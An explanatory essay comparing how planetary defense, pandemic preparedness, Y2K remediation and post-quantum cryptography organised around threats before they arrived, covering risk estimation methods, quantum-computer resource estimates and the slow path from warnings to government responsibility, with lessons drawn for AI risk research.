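# How research fields organized around threats that did not yet exist: planetary defense, pandemic preparedness, Y2K and post-quantum cryptography, and what they teach AI risk research

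## Four threats known in advance

Planetary defense, pandemic preparedness, Y2K remediation and post-quantum cryptography are four fields built to deal with a harm before it arrived. Planetary defense is the work of finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth, predicting impacts, and preparing to deflect the objects or withstand the impacts. Pandemic preparedness means the surveillance, plans, stockpiles and research that governments put in place before an outbreak. Y2K remediation was the effort, mostly in the late 1990s, to find and repair software that stored years as two digits and would misread 2000 as 1900. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum computers. Quantum computers compute with the quantum states of objects such as atoms, and only small ones exist so far. In each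 field, specialists had to persuade others to spend money on something that had not happened yet. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have the same task, and some look to these fields for precedents.

### Asteroid impacts

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to the Earth's. Most are small, and most small ones break up in the air. The one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 flattened about 2,000 square kilometers of almost empty forest. Over a city, it would have killed a great many people. An object ten kilometers across would endanger everyone, more through hunger than through the blast.

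The evidence for that last claim came from a project with a different aim. The physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel wanted to know how long a centimeter of clay near Gubbio, Italy, had taken to settle. The clay marks the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs and perhaps half of all genera died out. Iridium is rarer in the Earth's crust than in meteorites, so if meteoritic dust fell at a steady rate, the amount of iridium in the clay might show how long the layer took to form. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980) instead reported a jump in iridium at the boundary, from about 0.3 parts per billion to 9.1. None of the 27 other elements measured even doubled. Clay seams just below the boundary held no detectable iridium, which was evidence against the idea that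 clay simply collects it, and iridium rose about 160-fold at the same boundary in Denmark. The paper proposed that an asteroid 10 ± 4 kilometers across had thrown about 60 times its own mass of pulverized rock into the atmosphere, and that the finest dust stayed up for several years and darkened the sky until photosynthesis failed.

Astronomers had already begun the first major search for near-Earth objects in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022). The Alvarez group added an explanation of how one impact could cause starvation worldwide. Geologists later linked the clay to a buried crater at Chicxulub, in Mexico.

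### Pandemics

A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads across continents. Planners most often had in mind the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people, unusually many of them young adults. More often, the old and the already sick die first, and countries with few hospitals wait longest for vaccines.

By the 1970s many doctors in rich countries thought that antibiotics and vaccines had largely beaten infectious disease. AIDS undid that confidence. Doctors first described it in 1981, after the virus had been spreading unnoticed for decades. In May 1989 Stephen Morse, a virologist at Rockefeller University in New York, organized a conference on emerging viruses in Washington, backed by the US National Institutes of Health. Morse argued that most "new" viruses are existing animal viruses that pass to people because of human activity, such as clearing forests or moving livestock.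 The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the virologist Robert Shope then led a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health. Its report, *Emerging Infections* (1992), gave six causes of emergence, including travel and trade, changes in land use, and the decay of public health services. The committee could not name the next pathogen, but it called for surveillance that could detect one early and the capacity to make vaccines and drugs quickly.

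### The year-2000 date error

Software that keeps only the last two digits of a year cannot distinguish 2000 from 1900. A program calculating interest from 1999 to 2000 would subtract 99 from 00 and get minus 99 years. According to an article in The Conversation, specialists feared wrong interest payments, monitoring software shutting down as expired, hospital systems prescribing the wrong drugs, and failures spreading from one network to the next until power or telephones went out. Small failures came early. Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K teams at Deloitte Consulting, recalled in an oral history from Columbia Engineering that in the late 1980s a British grocer's computer rejected a delivery of tinned meat with a use-by date of 01/00 because it was apparently more than 80 years old.

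Two-digit years originally made sense because storage was limited and expensive. Punch cards had 80 columns, and in 1963 a megabyte of disk storage cost about $175 a month to lease. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) puts the saving from dropping the century at around 1 percent of all data. The practice continued after the need for it had passed. IBM's System/360 computers of 1964 had room for four digits, but customers wanted to keep running their old programs, so IBM built in a way to run them, which preserved the two-digit years.

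A clear public warning of the Y2K problem came about twenty years ahead, in 1979, and readers mostly laughed at it. A timeline in Time gives that year for the first widely published prediction, and Robert Bemer, an American programmer who helped create the business language COBOL, later dated his own warning to an article of that year, "Time and the Computer". Bemer is usually credited with the first published warning in 1971, and Time's *The History And The Hype* counted his *What's the Date?* (1971), in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*, as a Y2K warning. But that article is mostly about writing dates in year-month-day order. One sentence urges "extreme caution" with shortened years in "mechanical processing", and the article never mentions the year 2000. Bemer had, however, been lobbying for four-digit years with 47 colleagues since 1960. In 1978 Peter de Jager, a computer operator for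 IBM in Canada, raised the same problem with his boss, who told him that somebody would fix it by 2000.

### Quantum computers and encryption

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no ordinary computer has recovered the primes from a product of the length that careful users choose. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on the difficulty of recovering those primes.

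In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at AT&T, found a method by which a quantum computer could close it. The method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, pick a smaller number such as 7, raise it to higher and higher powers, and write down the remainder each time after dividing by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1, and then start again, so the pattern has length four. Take half that length as a power: 7² is 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, and those are the primes. (Some starting numbers fail, and then one picks another.)

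For a 617-digit number, the length of a common RSA key, the pattern is much too long for an ordinary computer to find this way. A quantum computer can hold a weighted combination of an enormous number of powers and compute all their remainders together. Reading the machine then would yield just one remainder, at random. So the operator first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the useless outcomes largely cancel and the ones that reveal the length of the pattern reinforce each other. The US standards agency NIST has described such a machine as sifting through all the possible prime factors simultaneously, but that description omits the cancelling, which is needed to read out the length of the pattern.

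The number of steps grows only modestly as the key gets longer, and a similar method solves the discrete logarithm problem, on which most other public-key systems in use depend. Shor wrote in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that "nobody knows how to build a quantum computer", but engineers have since built small ones. A machine large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography in use is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026), current devices have hundreds to a few thousand qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, while an attack would take hundreds of thousands or more.

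Anyone able to tap a line can record encrypted data today and read it once a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". NIST's examples of data at risk include health records, financial data, intellectual property and national security information. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a sum. If the years the data must stay secret plus the years it will take to replace the encryption exceed the years until a CRQC arrives, some of the data will be exposed while it still needs to be secret. For example, if medical records must stay private for 25 years and replacing the encryption takes ten, a CRQC that arrives in 30 years is five years too early. The sum applies only to secrets, because an attacker can't forge a signature until a CRQC exists.

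### What "did not yet exist" means in each case

The next asteroid to do serious damage is already in orbit, and once astronomers have tracked it, they can compute its path decades ahead. The next pandemic pathogen may be circulating in bats or pigs, or may still be a mutation or two away, and no calculation will predict when it will start a pandemic. Both fields can at least reason from records of past impacts and pandemics.

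The date of the Y2K threat was known, and the faulty code was in machines that their owners could test. The uncertainty was about how widespread the failures would be. De Jager pointed out that a bank might run more than 50,000 programs, with the output of one feeding the next. Nobody could therefore say how many would fail or what else would fail with them.

The method of attack for a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is proven, but no such machine exists yet. There are no earlier cases from which to estimate when one will arrive, and the date depends on engineering that may advance quickly or stall. Part of the harm can begin before the machine exists, because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

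| | Asteroid impact | Pandemic | Y2K | CRQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance knowledge** | Past impacts; a computable orbit once astronomers find the object | Past pandemics; next pathogen and place unknown | Exact cause; number and severity of failures unknown | Proven algorithm; no machine yet |
| **Deadline** | None until someone finds an object on a collision course | None | January 1, 2000, with some failures earlier | Unknown; governments set their own target dates |
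| **Known remedy** | Deflection; evacuation for small objects | Partial: specific vaccines and drugs often come only after the outbreak starts | Repair or replace each affected system | New algorithms, with NIST standards since 2024 |
| **Who pays** | Governments, above all the US through NASA | Governments, international bodies, charities | The owner of each system | The owner of each system |
| **Who gains** | Nobody from an impact | Nobody from a natural outbreak; possibly a user of biological weapons | Nobody from the failures; consultants from the repairs | Spies and criminals who could read or forge messages; sellers of new encryption |

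The last row matters because the deadline for post-quantum cryptography could pass without the defenders knowing. No one conceals an asteroid, but a government that owned a CRQC would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

The remedy for the quantum threat is also less settled than it was a month ago. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical attack, developed by an AI model, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's first three post-quantum standards. *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026) explains that the attack beats older methods only on versions far larger than any in use. Membrey works for a company that sells post-quantum protection, and still recommends switching. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that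 the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST's statement names no algorithms. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much has changed, or whether some of the harm people expected from quantum computers could happen without them.

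### Four recurring terms

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Planetary defense had one in July 1994, when astronomers around the world watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. The collision made people see impacts as something that could still happen.

A mandate is a law or order that makes a named body responsible for a task, sometimes without providing money for it. A 2005 US law set NASA the goal of finding near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across, but as late as 2009 NASA was spending less than $4 million a year on the search, according to The Space Review.

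Health officials complain of a panic-and-neglect cycle, in which spending jumps after an emergency and falls as the memory fades. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators in 2001, Congress sharply raised funding for state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies, then let much of the increase lapse over the following years.

Successful prevention leaves no visible harm, so it looks unnecessary afterwards. This is now commonly called the prevention paradox, though the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase to describe how a measure can do a lot for a population but very little for each person in it. When January 2000 brought only minor trouble, some people concluded that programmers had invented the danger to get paid. An exaggerated threat also leaves no visible harm, so a quiet outcome alone can't show whether the threat was prevented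 or exaggerated.

### Why AI risk researchers look at these cases

AI risk research is technical and policy work on severe harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. People in the field want to know whether early work on a predicted danger tends to help. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* lists six features that would make a past effort closely comparable to work on AI risk: a novel problem, little concern among leading scientists, a complicated prediction, a remedy useful for nothing else, little feedback along the way, and a start at least fifteen years ahead. Few successful efforts seem to have all six, which could mean that such efforts usually fail or that people rarely attempt them. Its examples are mostly the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts in the 1930s and 1940s to manage the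 danger of nuclear weapons. None of the four cases here has all six features. Pandemics are not novel, asteroid orbits are simple physics, and Y2K teams could test their repairs. Post-quantum cryptography probably comes closest, with a complicated prediction, a fairly narrow remedy and decades of lead time, but its researchers get feedback whenever somebody breaks a proposed algorithm. AI no longer fits the list perfectly either, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, have publicly warned of catastrophe since 2023. The four cases are therefore weak evidence about whether early work on AI will succeed, but better evidence about practical matters, such as how specialists get an agency to take responsibility for a danger it has never dealt with.

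## How each danger was estimated

An official deciding whether to pay for protection needs to know roughly how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Astronomers and epidemiologists could start by counting past impacts and pandemics. Y2K teams and quantum engineers had no past cases to count, so they estimated the size of the job by adding up the lines of code to repair or the qubits to build. Estimating when a quantum computer will break today's encryption is harder still and relies heavily on expert opinion.

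### Counting impacts and pandemics

The Moon has no weather to wear its craters away, and geologists have dated several lunar plains using rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back. They divide the number of craters on a plain by its age to get an impact rate, then adjust that rate for the Earth's larger size and stronger gravity. Telescopes provide a separate check. There are a little under 1,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometer, and each has on average about one chance in 500 million of hitting the Earth in a given year, so one should hit roughly every 500,000 years.

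Astronomers haven't seen all of these asteroids. They infer the total from how often a survey picks up objects that they already know. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids a telescope detects are in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 95 percent complete. (The true figure is probably a little lower, because the missing asteroids tend to have orbits that make them hard to see.)

In a 1994 article in *Nature*, the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison turned the impact rate into a personal risk of death. If an impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide happens every 500,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity, one person's risk is one in two million per year, or about 1 in 27,000 over a 75-year life. Chapman and Morrison put an American's lifetime risk at about 1 in 20,000, the same as their figure for dying in a plane crash. But their range ran from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in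 250,000, mainly because nobody knew how large an object has to be to cause a worldwide famine. The frequency came from counting, while the death toll came from models of dust and crops and a good deal of judgment.

The comparison with plane crashes is also a bit misleading. Planes crash every year, whereas nearly all the expected asteroid deaths come from a single event that will not happen in most people's lifetimes. The 1994 figure is out of date, because astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Astronomers can now estimate the danger from those asteroids using their known orbits instead of an average impact rate.

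Economists calculated pandemic losses in much the same way. For each level of severity, they estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic at least that bad, then multiplied deaths by probability across all the levels to get the expected deaths per year. For example, a pandemic that kills 50 million people and comes once a century contributes 500,000 expected deaths a year, although in most years it kills nobody.

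*The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), by Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers, estimated that pandemic influenza would cause an average of more than 700,000 deaths a year. Earlier estimates of its cost had mostly counted lost income, which the paper put at $80 billion a year. The paper added $490 billion for the deaths themselves, using studies of how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. The total, $570 billion a year, was about 0.7 percent of world income, toward the low end of the range that economists were then giving for climate change.

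Most of that total depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. The $490 billion works out to about $700,000 per expected death, and a different but defensible value would change the total by hundreds of billions. The probabilities are also uncertain. Influenza has caused perhaps a dozen pandemics since 1700, and only one in the modern record resembles 1918, so the estimated chance of the worst kind, which accounts for most of the expected deaths, is based on very few cases.

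Estimates made since COVID-19 are higher. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, reports a model based on historical outbreaks that gives about a 20 percent chance, over the next decade, of a respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. That is about 2 percent a year, or one roughly every 45 years, compared with the once-a-century figure many people repeated in 2020. Expected deaths come to about 2.5 million a year, and expected losses from influenza are roughly twice those from new coronaviruses. I would not read the increase from 700,000 to 2.5 million as a rise in the danger itself, because the two models cover different diseases and treat the rarest events differently. These figures also don't measure how ready any country is, which the Global Health Security Index began trying to score in 2019.

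### Rating a single asteroid

When astronomers find a particular asteroid that might hit Earth, they rate the danger on the Torino and Palermo scales, because an average impact rate is little help in judging a single object.

Astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999, the year after a brief false alarm over the asteroid 1997 XF11, to tell the public about impact risks. It combines the probability and energy of an impact into a whole number from 0 to 10. A 0 means that the chance of impact is negligible or the object is too small to do damage on the ground. A 1 is a routine discovery, 2 to 4 deserve astronomers' attention, and 5 to 7 are serious but uncertain threats. Ratings of 8 to 10 are only for collisions that are sure to happen, and a 10 means that the impact could wreck the climate worldwide.

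The Palermo scale is for specialists, who need to rank objects that would nearly all get a 0 on the Torino scale. It compares the risk from one object with the risk that some other object of at least the same energy will hit first:

PS = log10[P / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability that the object hits, T is the number of years until it might, and E is the energy of the impact in megatons of TNT. The background frequency, f, is the number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the object is as threatening as the background over the same period. Because the scale is logarithmic, +1 means ten times the background and −2 means a hundredth of it.

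The asteroid 2024 YR4 makes a good example. A telescope in Chile discovered it in December 2024, and on February 18, 2025, its chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032, peaked at about 3.1 percent. So P is 0.031 and T is 7.8. An asteroid of roughly its size and speed would release about 8 megatons:

- f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) = 0.0057 per year, or one such impact every 176 years
- f × T = 0.0057 × 7.8 = 0.044
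- P / (f × T) = 0.031 / 0.044 = 0.70
- PS = log10(0.70) = about −0.16

Over nearly eight years, this rock was therefore about 70 percent as likely to hit Earth as all other objects combined that would strike with at least as much energy. That is very high for the Palermo scale, where values below −2 are normal.

The result is imprecise, partly because astronomers in early 2025 could estimate the asteroid's size only from its brightness, which fitted any width from 40 to 90 meters. Energy grows with the cube of the width, so the same calculation gives about −0.5 for 40 meters and +0.4 for 90. The background formula is also uncertain. By some other estimates, impacts of this size are several times rarer, and the asteroid would have scored above zero even at 8 megatons.

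The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which means at least a 1 percent chance of an impact that could destroy a local area. It also prompted the first threat notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies. Within a week of the peak in the estimated chance of impact, more observations had lowered it to a few thousandths of a percent.

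An asteroid's estimated chance of impact often rises and then collapses, and this does not mean that anyone made a mistake. Suppose the first observations narrow the asteroid's position on the day of the encounter to a strip a million kilometers long, and the Earth, 12,700 kilometers wide, lies somewhere in it. If all positions in the strip are equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3 percent. More observations then shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometers. If the Earth is still inside, it takes up a larger share of the strip and the chance rises to 3.2 percent, but if it is outside, the chance falls to zero.

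Before those extra observations, the Earth had a 40 percent chance of staying inside the strip, which would raise the risk to 3.2 percent, and a 60 percent chance of falling outside it, which would lower the risk to zero. The average of those outcomes is about 1.3 percent, the same as the first estimate. An asteroid that is going to miss will often look more and more dangerous until the strip no longer includes the Earth, but a rise so far is no reason to expect another one.

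The same thing happened with the Moon. When the chance of an Earth impact vanished, 2024 YR4 still had a 1.7 percent chance of hitting the Moon on the same day, and further observations raised it to about 4 percent. The asteroid then became too faint to follow, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for another look. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how a team found two short windows in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might see it against stars with precisely known positions. Webb detected it on February 18 and 26. These observations made the asteroid's predicted position at the time of the encounter more than 30 times as precise. It is now expected to pass 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center, give or take 800.

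Seven years before a possible impact, telescope observations reduced its probability from a few percent to zero. No other field in this comparison can rule out a threat that way.

### Pricing the Y2K repairs

To estimate the cost of Y2K repairs, a company first listed its programs, then searched the code for dates and multiplied the number of lines by a price per line for repair and testing. The US Social Security Administration, for example, had more than 30 million lines of its own code. Consultants in the mid-1990s were quoting roughly a dollar a line, which put the job at about $30 million. An organization could check its estimate by repairing a few programs first and timing the work.

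The best-known estimate came from the consultancy Gartner, which forecast that Y2K repairs would cost between 300 and 600 billion dollars worldwide. At a dollar a line, that implies 300 to 600 billion lines of code. Nobody had counted the world's software, and much of it belonged to companies that had lost track of it, so the forecast combined an engineering estimate of the price per line with a guess about the number of lines.

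Unlike the asteroid and pandemic figures, Gartner's figure was the forecast cost of fixing the problem. It did not include the probability that power stations or banks would fail, or the damage if they did, so people who cited the billions as a measure of the danger were using the wrong number.

### How large a quantum computer would have to be

Physical qubits are so error-prone that engineers plan to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over hundreds of them, which the machine continually checks for errors. To estimate the size of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), researchers therefore first work out how many logical qubits and operations Shor's algorithm needs to break a given key. They then calculate how many physical qubits would keep the logical ones reliable until the algorithm finishes.

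*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048, the common 617-digit version, would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå assumed a flat grid where each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbors and one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. They also assumed that each round of error correction takes a microsecond and that the control electronics need ten microseconds to react. Previous estimates in their survey ranged from 6.5 billion qubits in 2009 to 170 million earlier in 2019, though some assumed quite different hardware. They called their own results "ballpark figures".

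Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimated number of physical qubits twentyfold. It kept the same hardware assumptions, so the saving came entirely from better methods. Researchers had widely believed that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes at least 2,048 logical qubits, because the machine has to hold numbers of that length. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published a method that needs only a little over half that many. It does the arithmetic in pieces, on the remainders left after dividing by many small primes, and keeps only an approximate result. But it uses about 2 trillion resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney cut that number by a factor of more than 100 and packed idle logical qubits more tightly. The resulting machine would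 be much smaller than the 2019 design but slower, taking just under a week instead of eight hours.

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much web traffic. Its keys are far shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer can break them. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google and elsewhere estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, on a flat grid with the same error rate, could break a 256-bit key in 18 to 23 minutes. They withheld the circuits, but Żarski and colleagues note that an independent group published a construction with similar resource requirements in June.

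The last of the three estimates, half a million qubits, is for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, while the first two, 20 million and one million, are for a different target. People often quote all three as a single decline, but the fair comparison for the last is an earlier elliptic-curve estimate of about 9 million qubits.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Main hardware assumptions |
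|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |

Estimates of the number of qubits needed are much lower for hardware that is harder to build. Babbush and colleagues discuss a design called Pinnacle, which would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits. It would take nearly a month, and each qubit would need links to ten others, some far away on the chip. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists a Caltech design with as few as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms, which are much slower than superconducting circuits.

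*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. A cat qubit is a superconducting qubit designed to suppress bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, so the machine mostly has to correct the other kind. The main estimate assumes no bit-flips, which in practice means about one per qubit per century. If they happen once an hour instead, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits.

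All these estimates describe a machine that would be large enough if the assumptions hold. A better algorithm may show that a smaller machine is enough, as happened in 2025. Real hardware can also require more qubits than estimated. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's million-qubit figure assumes a chip with no defective qubits.

The largest existing quantum computers had roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits in June 2026, and the best demonstrations of logical qubits reached about a hundred, according to *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026). The attack the Google group estimated would need more than 400 times as many physical qubits, and they would have to work together for the whole calculation. No group had yet run the full elliptic-curve attack on even a tiny key of the standard type when *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers,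 Doyle and Foo, 2025) proposed a series of test problems from 6 to 256 bits.

### When the machine might arrive

Closing a 400- to 500-fold gap takes about nine doublings. If the largest machines double in size every year, they will close it around 2035. If they double every two and a half years, it will take until the late 2040s. Gershteyn and Alber consider both rates plausible, so a modest disagreement about how fast the machines grow moves the date by more than a decade.

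Their full model also lets the required number of qubits keep falling, and adds 2 to 12 years for turning many qubits into a working machine. The middle of its range is near 2052, while surveys of experts center on 2038 to 2040. Gershteyn and Alber had no principled reason to prefer either source, so they weighted them equally and got about a one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035, 30 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Raising the weight on the surveys from a quarter to three quarters raises the 2035 figure from 8 to 24 percent. Gershteyn and Alber come from outside quantum computing, but they are unusually open about how much the answer depends on that weighting. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, who make more optimistic assumptions about hardware, have scenarios in which a 256-bit key is broken between 2027 and 2033.

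Mosca's sum makes such a date useful to somebody who has to plan. With x for the years of secrecy, y for the years of migration and z for the years until a CRQC, some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose a foreign ministry in 2026 must keep its cables secret for 20 years and will finish replacing its encryption in 2030. Then x is 20 and y is 4. If a CRQC arrives in 2040, z is 14. The sum of x and y exceeds z by 10, which is the number of years of traffic at risk, from 2020 to 2030. A cable from 2021, for example, must stay secret until 2041, a year after the CRQC arrives. Cables from before 2020 will no longer need to be secret by 2040.

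Six of those ten years have already passed. If an adversary recorded the cables, the ministry can no longer protect them, and faster migration would protect only later cables. A shop protecting card numbers that expire after four years is in a much better position. With the same migration date, it needs z to be at least 8, meaning no CRQC before 2034. On Gershteyn and Alber's figures, the chance of a CRQC by then is below one in six.

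The inequality is simple arithmetic. An organization can decide how long its data must stay secret (x) and plan how long migration will take (y), but any estimate of when a quantum computer will break its current encryption (z) rests partly on engineering and partly on opinion. Treating z as one known year hides that. It makes more sense for the organization to decide what chance of exposure it will accept, and then work back to a migration date.

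### Weaknesses that do not depend on qubit counts

Mosca's z usually stands for the time until a quantum computer arrives, but mathematicians or AI systems could also find a better attack. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave some details of the discoveries behind the US government's warning three days earlier. Researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November attack on lattice cryptography.

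Outsiders can at least estimate the danger from the lattice attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two lattice standards. The group expects the attack to improve, but recommends continuing the switch from older systems because a quantum computer could break those with vastly less effort.

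No comparable public figure exists for the newer weaknesses because the companies have not published their methods. Both companies have still moved the deadline for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

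## How warnings became government responsibilities

In all four fields, a government body took charge of at least part of the problem about twenty years after the first clear technical warning.

| Field | Clear warning | Government body takes charge | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary defense | The Alvarez group's impact paper, 1980 | NASA's near-Earth object program office, 1998 | 18 |
| Pandemics | The Washington conference on emerging viruses, 1989 | US assistant secretary for preparedness and response, 2006 | 17 |
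| Y2K | Bemer's article, 1979 | President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, 1998 | 19 |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Shor's algorithm, 1994 | NIST's call for new algorithms, 2016 | 22 |

The figures are this close partly because of the dates chosen. The wait for Y2K was under five years if counted from 1993, when the trade press took it up. The wait for asteroids was 36 years if counted to 2016, when NASA opened an office for planetary defense as a whole. The delays also had different causes. Asteroid and pandemic specialists had no deadline and made most of their progress after frightening events. Y2K had a deadline, and the government organized itself as it approached. Cryptographers needed neither an event nor a new law, because two US agencies were already responsible for the government's encryption.

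### Asteroids: the plan came before the comet

On March 23, 1989, an asteroid later named Asclepius crossed the Earth's orbit at a point where the Earth had been six hours earlier. Astronomers noticed it only after it had passed. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) used the near miss to argue for a proper search. AIAA's *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990) estimated that an impact would have released the energy of 1,000 to 2,500 megatons of TNT, and that an object of this size probably goes by undetected every two or three years. Existing searches were finding only 10 to 20 Earth-crossing asteroids a year, while more than a thousand large ones were still unknown. AIAA called for more telescopes costing $2 million to $3 million each, a separate study of how to deflect an asteroid, and a plan with a budget, a schedule and assigned responsibilities.

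Congress responded by telling NASA to study the problem. The House science committee reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would do so much harm that it was prudent to prepare (NASA, *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements*, 2008). NASA convened a group of astronomers, who delivered their report in 1992. They took the name "Spaceguard" from an asteroid warning system in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

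NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* proposed a network of six telescopes across both hemispheres, each with a 2.5-meter mirror. The network would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The astronomers concentrated on objects wider than a kilometer because they estimated that the threshold for a worldwide disaster was between one and two kilometers. At the existing rate of discovery, a nearly complete survey would have taken more than a century. The new network would find over 90 percent of the threatening asteroids of that size in two decades. The House held a hearing in March 1993, but nobody built the network.

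The last fragment of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter on July 22, 1994. On August 3, the House science committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, all the comets and asteroids wider than a kilometer that cross the Earth's orbit. The House passed a bill with that instruction, but the bill never became law. NASA still set up a second working group, led by Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers. In 1998 the agency adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of these objects within a decade and opened an office to coordinate the search.

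Accounts differ on who set the 1998 goal. Landis, Johnson and Fast call it a directive from Congress in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* says NASA announced the goal itself after the House had expressed its wishes in bills. The second account fits the legislative record better. NASA accepted the job under political pressure, and Congress did not legally require a survey until 2005, when it set the harder target of finding objects 140 meters across.

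The Space Review argues that without the comet, detection policy would have advanced far more slowly, if at all. The timing supports that view, since the House acted within two weeks. But the House asked for something close to the survey that astronomers had proposed in 1992, and NASA still took four years to adopt the goal. Even then, the searchers mostly had to refurbish old telescopes. The comet created political support for a plan that already existed. Without that plan, Congress would have had to order a study first, and interest might have faded before the study was finished.

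In February 2013, a meteor about 18 meters wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people. Delegates to a United Nations subcommittee on space were meeting in Vienna that week, and they already had a proposal for international cooperation on asteroids that specialists had spent years drafting. Later that year the UN endorsed the two groups in the proposal. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which had over 70 members from about 30 countries by May 2025, collects observations and would inform governments of a threat. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to plan how they might deflect an object, but neither group can order a government to launch a mission.

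### A mandate with one full-time official

NASA's auditors did more than the meteor to bring about a planetary defense office. The Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) found that one official was managing 64 grants, orders and contracts, with no overall plan or milestones. That official was also involved in nearly every step of making and supervising the awards, which increased the risk of error or fraud. The auditors recommended a formal program, and NASA officials used that recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which opened in January 2016.

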